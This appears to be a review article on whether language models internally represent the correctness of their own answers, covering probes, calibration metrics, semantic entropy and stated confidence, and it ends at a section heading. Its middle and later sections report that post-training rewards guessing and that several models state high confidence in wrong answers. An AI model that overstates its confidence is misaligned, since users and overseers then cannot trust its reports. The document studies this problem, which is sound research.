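# Do Transformers Represent the Quality of Their Own Outputs? Evidence from Probes, Controls and Interventions

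## What self-assessment in a transformer means and how it is scored

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and almost every other current language model. It writes text one piece at a time, and for each piece it computes many intermediate numbers that users don't see. In this field, self-assessment means that some of those numbers carry information about the quality of the model's own output, such as whether an answer is right or a program will run. A model could use this information to decline to answer, ask for help or correct itself.

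Outsiders can read a model's intermediate numbers only if its developer has published the weights, the values the model learned in training. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, often in versions with 7 to 30 billion weights. Applying these results to the strongest commercial systems requires assuming that those systems work similarly.

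### From prompt to output

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A single word can be split into several tokens. In *PatchLens* (2026), Lincroft, Chan and colleagues count four for "Colosseum" in one version of Llama. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a typical mid-sized model, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

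At each layer two components add something to the vector. Attention brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector by itself:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, therefore describes it as a shared memory that successive layers update.

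After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so only the differences between logits matter. If YES and NO were the only candidates and the logit for YES were 2 points higher (a logit margin of 2), YES would get a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The model then selects one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. Under "greedy" decoding, it selects the most probable token.

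The attention mask prevents each token from drawing on later tokens, which limits what its hidden state can represent. At the last token of a prompt, the model has the whole question but none of the answer, so any information about success in that hidden state is a prediction. At the first token after a finished answer, often a line break, the model has both the question and the answer, so the hidden state can include an assessment of that answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on this constraint. If a request for a confidence rating comes after the answer, the model computed any assessment already present at the line break without being prompted to.

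### Correctness, probability, statement and hidden state

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney". Researchers can measure four different things here, and they do not always distinguish them.

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, however the model arrived at it. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and names any city but Canberra, it is wrong. Quality is broader than correctness, since an essay can be accurate and useless, but most studies reduce it to right or wrong because answer keys and unit tests supply those labels in large numbers. Even these labels can be wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) first graded four models with an automatic matcher that missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it failed to recognize right answers inside longer sentences. Correcting the grades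 moved the model whose confidence had looked most informative from first to third.

The probability the model gave "Sydney" is a property of its output distribution. For an answer of several tokens, researchers add up the log-probabilities of the tokens, and often divide by the number of tokens so that long answers do not score lower just because of their length. Cacioli uses this average and describes it as a measure of fluency. A model might give "Sydney" a high probability because the word so often appears near "Australia".

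A model can also generate text that assesses its answer. This text may be a stated confidence, such as "90% sure", or a self-judgement, such as YES when asked whether the answer is correct. Its wording depends on how the question is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five verbal labels. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.13, and 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher. A stated confidence may simply repeat the log-probability (psychologists would call this first-order confidence) or come from a partly separate evaluation of the answer (second-order confidence).

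Finally, a researcher can train a classifier on the model's hidden states to estimate whether an answer is correct. Given the state just after "Sydney", the classifier might output a probability of 0.3. That estimate comes from the classifier, and the model itself may not use the pattern the estimate is based on.

Measures of a model's confidence can differ from each other and from its accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the direction in Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states that best predicts accuracy is almost at right angles to the one that best predicts stated confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) removed from stated confidence everything it shares with log-probability. The remainder still predicted whether the model would later commit to an answer, but predicted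 correctness barely better than chance. Papers that report "confidence" should therefore say which kind they measured.

### Reading hidden states with a probe

The classifier in the Sydney example is a probe. In its usual linear form it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

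Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b the constant and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. A linear probe can do very little computation, so when it succeeds, the information was probably already in the hidden state in a fairly accessible form.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether the program a model writes for a task will pass unit tests. The probe reads the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. On tasks it had not trained on, the probe scored 0.881, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, so some of the information a probe uses may have little to do with self-assessment.

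Testing on held-out questions is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a training set of a few hundred examples. Choosing a layer can also inflate the score, since researchers usually train one probe per layer and keep the best, and the highest of thirty scores is partly due to luck. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the standard remedy, with one set of questions to train the probes, another to pick the layer and a third for the final score. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would agree with each other. In one case with very little usable data, the probe scored 0.71 on the 16 questions available for choosing a layer but 0.33, worse than chance, on the 12 test questions. They advise readers to treat that result as noise.

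When data are scarce, researchers can rotate the held-out portion instead, so that every question is used for testing once. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) does this in ten rounds. If a dataset contains several answers to one question, they must all go in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise the probe can score well by recognizing the question instead of assessing the answer.

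The token a probe reads determines whether it predicts the quality of a future answer or assesses one already written, and it is easy to read the wrong token by mistake. An early version of Ghosh and colleagues' software kept recording after the model had begun to write, so data meant to cover only the prompt also included answer tokens. Researchers also choose the label. Miao and Ungar had their models answer each question 50 times and used the share of correct answers as a graded label. A single direction in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B tracked that share with a correlation of 0.80.

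### Changing hidden states

A successful probe shows only that information is present in the hidden states. Because "decodability is not causality," as Zhang and colleagues put it, researchers test whether the model relies on the information by changing the hidden states and observing the output.

Steering adds a vector to the hidden states to see how behaviour changes. The vector is commonly the average state on high-confidence questions minus the average on low-confidence ones. Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In Lincroft and colleagues' illustration, copying a state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer from Rome to Paris, so that state was sufficient to produce the new answer. Ablation tests whether behaviour depends on the information in a hidden state by removing it, for example by replacing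 the state with an average over many inputs.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active "features" from a dictionary, which often has 16 to 128 times as many features as the state has dimensions. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, and researchers can read them as they would a probe's output or turn them up and down as they would a steering vector.

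### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two largely independent ways. One is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers to which a model gives 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, one groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

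The other desirable property is discrimination, which means giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers that score above it against the share of wrong answers that do. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

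Suppose two correct answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.2. These form four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is three out of four, or 0.75.

A model that assigns 75% confidence to every answer and is right 75% of the time has perfect calibration and an ECE of zero. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Discrimination can also be perfect when calibration is very poor. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the hypothetical example of someone who assigns 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every wrong one.

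Stated confidence in real data can resemble the always-75% model. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, about half the 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But sampled agreement had twice the resolution, which measures how far accuracy differs between confidence groups. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average success rate. ECE also depends on how answers are grouped. The four answers above have an ECE of 0.35 if each forms its own group and 0.10 if they are split into two groups at a confidence of 0.5.

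AUROC is a better measure than ECE of whether a model carries information about its own errors. Poor calibration is often easy to fix, because adjusting the scores without changing their order can change ECE a great deal. Such an adjustment leaves AUROC unchanged, so it cannot make the scores better at separating correct outputs from errors.

Self-judgements are plain yes-or-no verdicts, and for these researchers borrow a measure from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out faint signals. It is called d-prime:

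d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correct answers that the model labels as correct, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that it labels as correct. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so d′, the difference between the two z-values, is measured in standard deviations. A model that labels right and wrong answers as correct at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

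Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions, of which 75.5% were right. The model endorsed 98% of the correct answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Those rounded rates give a d′ of 2.05 − 0.47, or about 1.6; the paper reports 1.67. The model can therefore tell right answers from wrong ones, though it is strongly biased towards endorsing answers. Simple accuracy would obscure most of this ability, because the model's verdicts were right about 82% of the time, not far above the 75.5% it would have scored by endorsing every answer.

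AUROC and d′ scores are hard to compare across different sets of questions. When Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp three different tasks, the AUROC of each model's confidence rose and fell with its ability at the task. A corrected measure, which compares the confidence ratings with what an ideal observer could have achieved, did not differ significantly between the tasks. Cacioli objects that this correction requires a task with two possible responses, which rules out open-ended questions. The safest comparisons are therefore between signals from the same model on the same questions.

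### Three questions for the evidence

A probe that beats chance on held-out questions is enough to show that a transformer's activations contain information about the quality of its answers, at least for the model and kind of question tested.

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting anything specific to that model, because some questions are hard for every model and the probe may have learned to recognize them. Ashuach and colleagues reserve the term "privileged knowledge" for information about a model's correctness that is in its own hidden states and that an outside observer cannot recover from another model's hidden states.

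A probe can detect a signal of output quality even if the model uses other information to produce its answers, confidence ratings and corrections, so whether the model uses the signal is a separate question.

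## Why training might produce self-assessment, and why it might not

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example dialogues and, usually, reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that score highly. Neither stage normally rewards the model directly for representing whether an answer is right, so such a representation would have to arise because it helps with something else.

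### Honest probabilities over tokens

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. This is a proper scoring loss, meaning that true probabilities minimise it on average. Suppose the next word in some context is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" a probability of q has an expected loss of

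−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

If an outcome has a true probability of 0.7 and a model assigns it probability q, the expected log loss is 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. The loss rises whether the assigned probability is too low or too high.

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so a calibrated probability for that token is also a calibrated probability for the answer. Open-ended answers are harder because a model can express the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

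### From tokens to whole answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain when a model's calibration should extend to the meanings of its answers. They sample a model's answer to a question many times and group the samples by meaning. They take the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, then among questions where this share is, for example, 70%, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

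Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time. Training could then lower the loss by reducing the probability of all wordings of the favoured answer, so that their combined probability falls from 70% to 60%. On these questions, the part of the loss that depends on the choice of answer would drop from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can reduce its loss.

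The next step is to assume that pretraining leaves no improvements that would be easy for the model to learn. Theorists have proved only weaker versions of this, but the assumption is modest because it does not require the model to be close to optimal overall.

Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on how the model writes. It generates one token at a time, so it must make a Paris-type answer less likely from the first token onwards, before any answer exists. The correct adjustment multiplies the probability of each candidate token by

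1 + (c − 1)g

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here c is the factor applied to the favoured answer, about 0.64 for a cut from 70% to 60%, and g is the chance that the model will end up giving the favoured answer if that token comes next. "Paris" has a g near 1, so it becomes less likely. "Rome" has a g near 0 and becomes more likely. "The" could begin either answer, and if it leaves the chance of a Paris-type answer at 70%, its probability does not change.

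To compute this, the model needs g, a forecast of its own behaviour. A model calibrated over answers should therefore have an estimate, before it writes anything, of how its answers would be distributed, but it does not need to represent which answer is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and 50 sampled answers per question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion weights. On mathematics, base models were poorly calibrated and underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first (a "chain of thought"). The theory predicts this poor calibration, because a model usually cannot predict at the start what answer a long calculation will give. On grade-school problems, the models' most common answer was almost always right, but it often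 made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained small add-on networks to predict the distribution of a Qwen2.5 model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it is a correlation on one set of mathematics problems and does not show that the models use such a prediction.

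A perfectly calibrated model can still make confident errors. It can give a false answer to a question in 90% of samples, as long as about 90% of the answers it gives that often are right. The theory also covers only questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Text is not truth

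In pretraining, the "right" continuation is whatever the document contains. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in a mathematical framework Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced in 2024, a fact is any statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. If most documents repeat a misconception, a model reduces its loss by repeating it too.

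Cleaning the data would not prevent all errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat a language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that a calibrated base model generates errors at least about twice as often as this classifier mislabels statements, provided that possible errors greatly outnumber valid statements. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern the classifier could use. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

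If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model's hidden states could not distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. But they could still indicate that the person is unfamiliar, which would be enough to predict that a guess will probably be wrong.

Training on text could also favour a representation of truth indirectly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a document that has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that tracks whether a passage has been true so far can therefore predict the rest better.

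A one-layer transformer trained on pairs of claims that were either both correct or both random first memorised the facts. Only later did it develop hidden states that a linear probe could separate into true and false. The separation arose because the model compared the attribute it predicted with the one in the text. When the two matched, their vectors largely cancelled out, and the smaller resulting vector made the model more confident about the second claim.

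This is an existence proof, and real text may provide only a weak incentive. In a corpus of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both definitely false 0.09% of the time, about double the 0.044% expected by chance. "Truth" in the toy model means the attribute that most often accompanies a subject in training. The comparison is also better suited to detecting other people's mistakes than the model's own, because if the model has written the attribute it expected, the two match even when both are wrong.

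### Why post-training can reward guessing

Reinforcement learning replaces the proper loss with a reward, which changes the best strategy. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right, the only alternative has a 40% chance, and a right answer earns one point. A model that gives the first answer with probability q has an expected reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so the best strategy is to give that answer every time. The model's confidence, measured by repeated sampling, would then be 100% even though its expected accuracy is only 60%.

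Nakkiran and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence in many post-trained models. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further on example dialogues, still with cross-entropy. A version that then went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two responses, was much worse. In 2023, OpenAI had reported a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4 after reinforcement learning.

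Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the field grades models. On most tests a correct answer earns one point, and both an error and "I don't know" earn nothing. A guess with any chance p of being right has an expected score of p, so it always beats declining to answer. The remedy they propose is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. Guessing then has an expected score of

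p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Benchmark scores are not training losses, but developers use them to choose data, methods and models, so the incentive can still shape what they release.

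Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the instructions stated how errors would be scored, all four declined more often as the penalty for errors rose. But they still declined far too rarely, and with penalties of three or nine points, every model scored below zero on 4,326 factual questions, worse than if it had declined them all.

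The same experiment tested a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when graders deducted a point for each error. The model's answers contained usable information about its uncertainty, but grading by accuracy alone penalised the use of that information.

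The argument about guessing concerns a model's outputs, and it is not a strong reason to expect post-training to erase information about correctness from the hidden states. Rewards for correct final answers may even encourage internal checking when the model can revise its reasoning before it finishes. A model that always sounds certain could therefore still have hidden states that differ between its good and bad guesses.

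### First-order and second-order confidence

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people, who often notice a mistake moments after making it. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, model someone who judges whether a pattern is moving left or right. In a first-order model, a single internal signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it. If the signal favours "right", the person answers "right" and their confidence in that answer cannot fall below 50%, so they may be unsure but can never conclude that the other answer was better.

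In a language model, the first-order signal is the probability the model used to choose its answer. Under greedy decoding, a one-token answer is always the one with the highest probability. The 50% floor applies only to choices between two options. On an open-ended question, the most probable answer may have a probability of only 30%, so a calibrated first-order system could correctly report that its answer is probably wrong, but it could not identify a better one.

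Error detection in the stronger sense requires evidence that did not determine the choice. Suppose generation favours answer A over answer B by 5 to 3, so the model writes A. Later evidence then favours B by 3 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

A : B = (5 × 1) : (3 × 3) = 5 : 9

The odds now favor B by 9 to 5, so the probability of A has fallen from 63% to 36%, which is a reason for the model to reject what it just wrote.

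Fleming and Daw call this the postdecisional case, and it resembles what happens in the human brain. In *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015) used recordings of electrical brain activity and found that the signal behind a decision keeps developing after the choice. How it developed then determined when, and how accurately, people reported their errors.

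Simple multiplication fails if the later evidence partly repeats the earlier evidence. If the second look is an exact copy of the first, the odds should stay at 5 to 3 in favour of A. The full second-order model handles this overlap by treating the choice and the confidence judgement as if they came from two people, a chooser and a judge, with related but different views of the same scene. The judge sees which answer the chooser gave and must infer how good the chooser's evidence was, allowing for the noise in each view and the correlation between them. As the two views become identical, the judge loses the ability to detect errors.

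The second-order model also implies that making a choice can inform confidence in it. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, the judge's own evidence favored neither option, but confidence was still about 70% because the chooser was usually right. They cite a matching result from an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which participants distinguished their right and wrong decisions better when they rated their confidence after deciding than before.

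### Why a model might evaluate an answer after writing it

While a transformer generates an answer, it has to use the question to retrieve a fact it has not yet written. Once the answer is finished, it can instead compute how well the answer fits the question.

Kumaran and colleagues compare generating an answer and evaluating it to recall and recognition in human memory. Someone may be unable to recall the capital of Australia yet recognise that "Sydney" is wrong. Generation resembles recall because the model uses the subject of the question to retrieve an associated fact. The answer's probability reflects the strength of that association, and a false association can be strong. Evaluating a finished answer is more like recognition because the model can also use the answer to retrieve facts. For example, "Sydney" might lead it to retrieve the fact that Sydney is the capital of New South Wales.

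Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model contains a simple version of this reverse lookup. The model retrieves the expected attribute from the subject. It also retrieves the subject that normally goes with the attribute it has read, and compares that subject with the actual one.

A model might learn during pretraining to check an answer once it is written, because what follows an answer in ordinary text may depend on whether the answer was right. A teacher might praise or correct it, for example. But the model uses the same weights to choose an answer and to check it, and attention during the check can also reach the hidden states from which the model chose the answer. The check is therefore at best partly independent of the choice, and only experiments can show how much it adds.

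### What each argument predicts

If the proper-loss argument is right, a probe should be able to predict success from the last token of the prompt, and should do better on direct answers than on answers that require long reasoning. Part of what it detects should be specific to the model, since two models can have different distributions of answers to the same question. The probe should do badly on self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model gives almost every time, because the model's answer distribution looks the same for these as for well-known facts.

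The difference between what training documents usually claim and what is true should show up in questions about popular misconceptions. On these questions, a signal that supposedly tracks correctness should follow the usual claim, even when an answer key disagrees.

The incentive to guess should make post-trained models sound more confident, but it should remove less information about correctness from their hidden states than from their statements. Probes should then separate right answers from wrong ones better than the models' statements do, and training that gives credit for abstaining should narrow the gap.

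On a purely first-order account, log-probabilities should predict a model's self-judgements as well as anything else can. A second-order account implies that stated confidence and the hidden state just after the answer will add information to log-probabilities, and that changing this hidden state will change the model's judgement of its answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-7B. The added information should help least when generation and evaluation share a mistake, as when a model has learned a false claim so thoroughly that it also judges the claim to be true.

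## Evidence from output probabilities, repeated sampling and direct questions

Researchers can test some of these predictions without looking at hidden states, by reading the probabilities a model gives to its own words, sampling several answers to the same question, or asking the model how confident it is. Sampling and asking work even on commercial models whose weights are secret. These methods also serve as baselines for probes, because a probe that does no better than a direct question or ten samples adds little practical information.

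### P(True) and P(IK)

Many later studies build on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic. It mainly tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

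To obtain P(True), the researchers had the model answer a question. They then put the question and the answer in a new prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability of "(A)". The method requires no training. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

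For models of every size, answers written by smaller models were the easiest to judge. A model may rate its own mistakes as plausible, and the prompt can strengthen this bias. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), some wrong answers received a confidence near zero when they appeared as the user's, but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own.

P(IK), the probability that "I know", estimates from the question alone how likely the model is to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and calculated the share that were right. They then added a new output to the model and trained it to predict this share, adjusting all the model's weights. Its success shows that a model can learn to predict which questions it will get right, but the original model may not have represented this in any accessible form. A linear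 probe is better evidence of what the original model represents because it leaves the model unchanged.

After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-weight version had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. It did better on arithmetic (0.928), but worse on Python programming (0.687), grade-school word problems (0.624) and guessing the last word of a passage (0.606). Training on every task except the word problems raised its AUROC on them to 0.752. Calibration transferred poorly, and the trivia-trained version was mostly underconfident on other tasks.

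P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article preceded the question.

### Temperature and wording

Reinforcement learning tends to push a model's probabilities towards 0 and 1. The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit z by a constant T before the softmax:

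p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. If YES leads NO by 2 points, a T of 2.5 cuts the lead to 0.8, and the probability of YES falls from 0.88 to 0.69. Researchers choose T using questions with known answers and then apply it to new ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that a T of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a post-trained model on three benchmarks. With two options, the adjustment cannot change the ranking of answers, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, it can reorder some questions, because the top option's probability also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options.

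The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of its token probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the sequence has a probability of 0.36. But this is the probability of one exact wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives 40% to "Canberra", 30% to "It's Canberra", 20% to "The capital is Canberra" and 10% to "Sydney". The most likely wording has a probability of only 40%, although the three wordings that answer Canberra add up to 90%.

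Multiple-choice answer letters avoid this problem. In four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, Kumaran found that temperature-scaled letter probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence reached only 0.53 to 0.65 when given as verbal labels and 0.51 to 0.68 when given as numbers. When models reason before answering, much of the uncertainty lies in the reasoning rather than the final letter. In these models, stated confidence did better than letter probabilities in four of seven comparisons.

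### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Their method samples about ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

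H = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

Semantic entropy is zero if every answer has the same meaning, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. In the simplest version, p(group) is the share of samples in the group. Suppose ten samples contain the four wordings above in the same proportions, appearing 4, 3, 2 and 1 times. The entropy of the wordings is 1.28, but the semantic entropy is only 0.33, since nine samples mean Canberra and one means Sydney. If the ten samples had instead named four different cities 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, both entropies would be 1.28, so only semantic entropy distinguishes varied phrasing from varied answers.

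Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of datasets and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. It predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). A simple probe, a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state, scored 0.687, so in this comparison it did worse than semantic entropy, which doesn't use hidden states.

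The method depends on grouping answers correctly by meaning. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. It also detects only errors that vary from sample to sample, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

### Asking a model how confident it is

Researchers obtain a stated confidence by asking for it in the prompt. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a percentage twice, once before they attempted a question and once after they saw their answer.

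Seeing the answer usually improved the estimates, though often only a little. On trivia, AUROC rose from 0.567 to 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.656 to 0.703 for Claude. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.500 (chance) to 0.791. But Claude's estimates got worse on logic puzzles, where its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695 and its calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472.

A model's apparent confidence also depends on how it is asked. Ghosh and colleagues offered their small Qwen2.5 models a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, a two-point penalty for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. When a model had stated a confidence of 90 or more, it passed 26.8% of the time. At 90% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so the stated confidence and the choice cannot both reflect one stable estimate.

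Recent frontier models remain overconfident in some tests. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of at least 90. Its average confidence was about 98, but only about 82% of the answers were right. However, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of its question types.

Research mathematics gives a more extreme example. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its estimates for the 87 suitable problems averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but it resolved only nine. The estimates were still of some use for ranking the problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model resolved 4 of the 17 problems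 it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. Nine successes, some of them on closely related problems, give only a rough estimate of how useful the ranking was.

In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on six benchmarks of reasoning, coding and image questions. They compared each model's stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers.

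| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of ten-sample agreement | Benchmarks on which stated confidence did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617–0.785 | 0.689–0.870 | 0 of 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.666–0.827 | 0.700–0.919 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.587–0.882 | 0.663–0.909 | 3 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.670–0.895 | 0.598–0.865 | 6 of 6 |

The best outside measure therefore depends on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one direct question was more informative than ten samples. Semantic entropy did slightly worse than simple agreement on the two multiple-choice benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues give detailed results. This is unsurprising because the option letters already group the answers by meaning.

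### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, with similar models that do not. Each model rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

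Higher accuracy does not fully explain the gain. On a set of unambiguous factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and it worsened when the researchers removed passages in which the model explored alternatives or backtracked. This suggests that a reasoning model's stated confidence draws partly on its written reasoning, which any reader could assess.

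More reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions in one domain that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Moving from low to high effort raised the calibration error by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because these questions were chosen for the models' consistent failure, any increase in confidence raises this error, so the result does not contradict the overall improvement.

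### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

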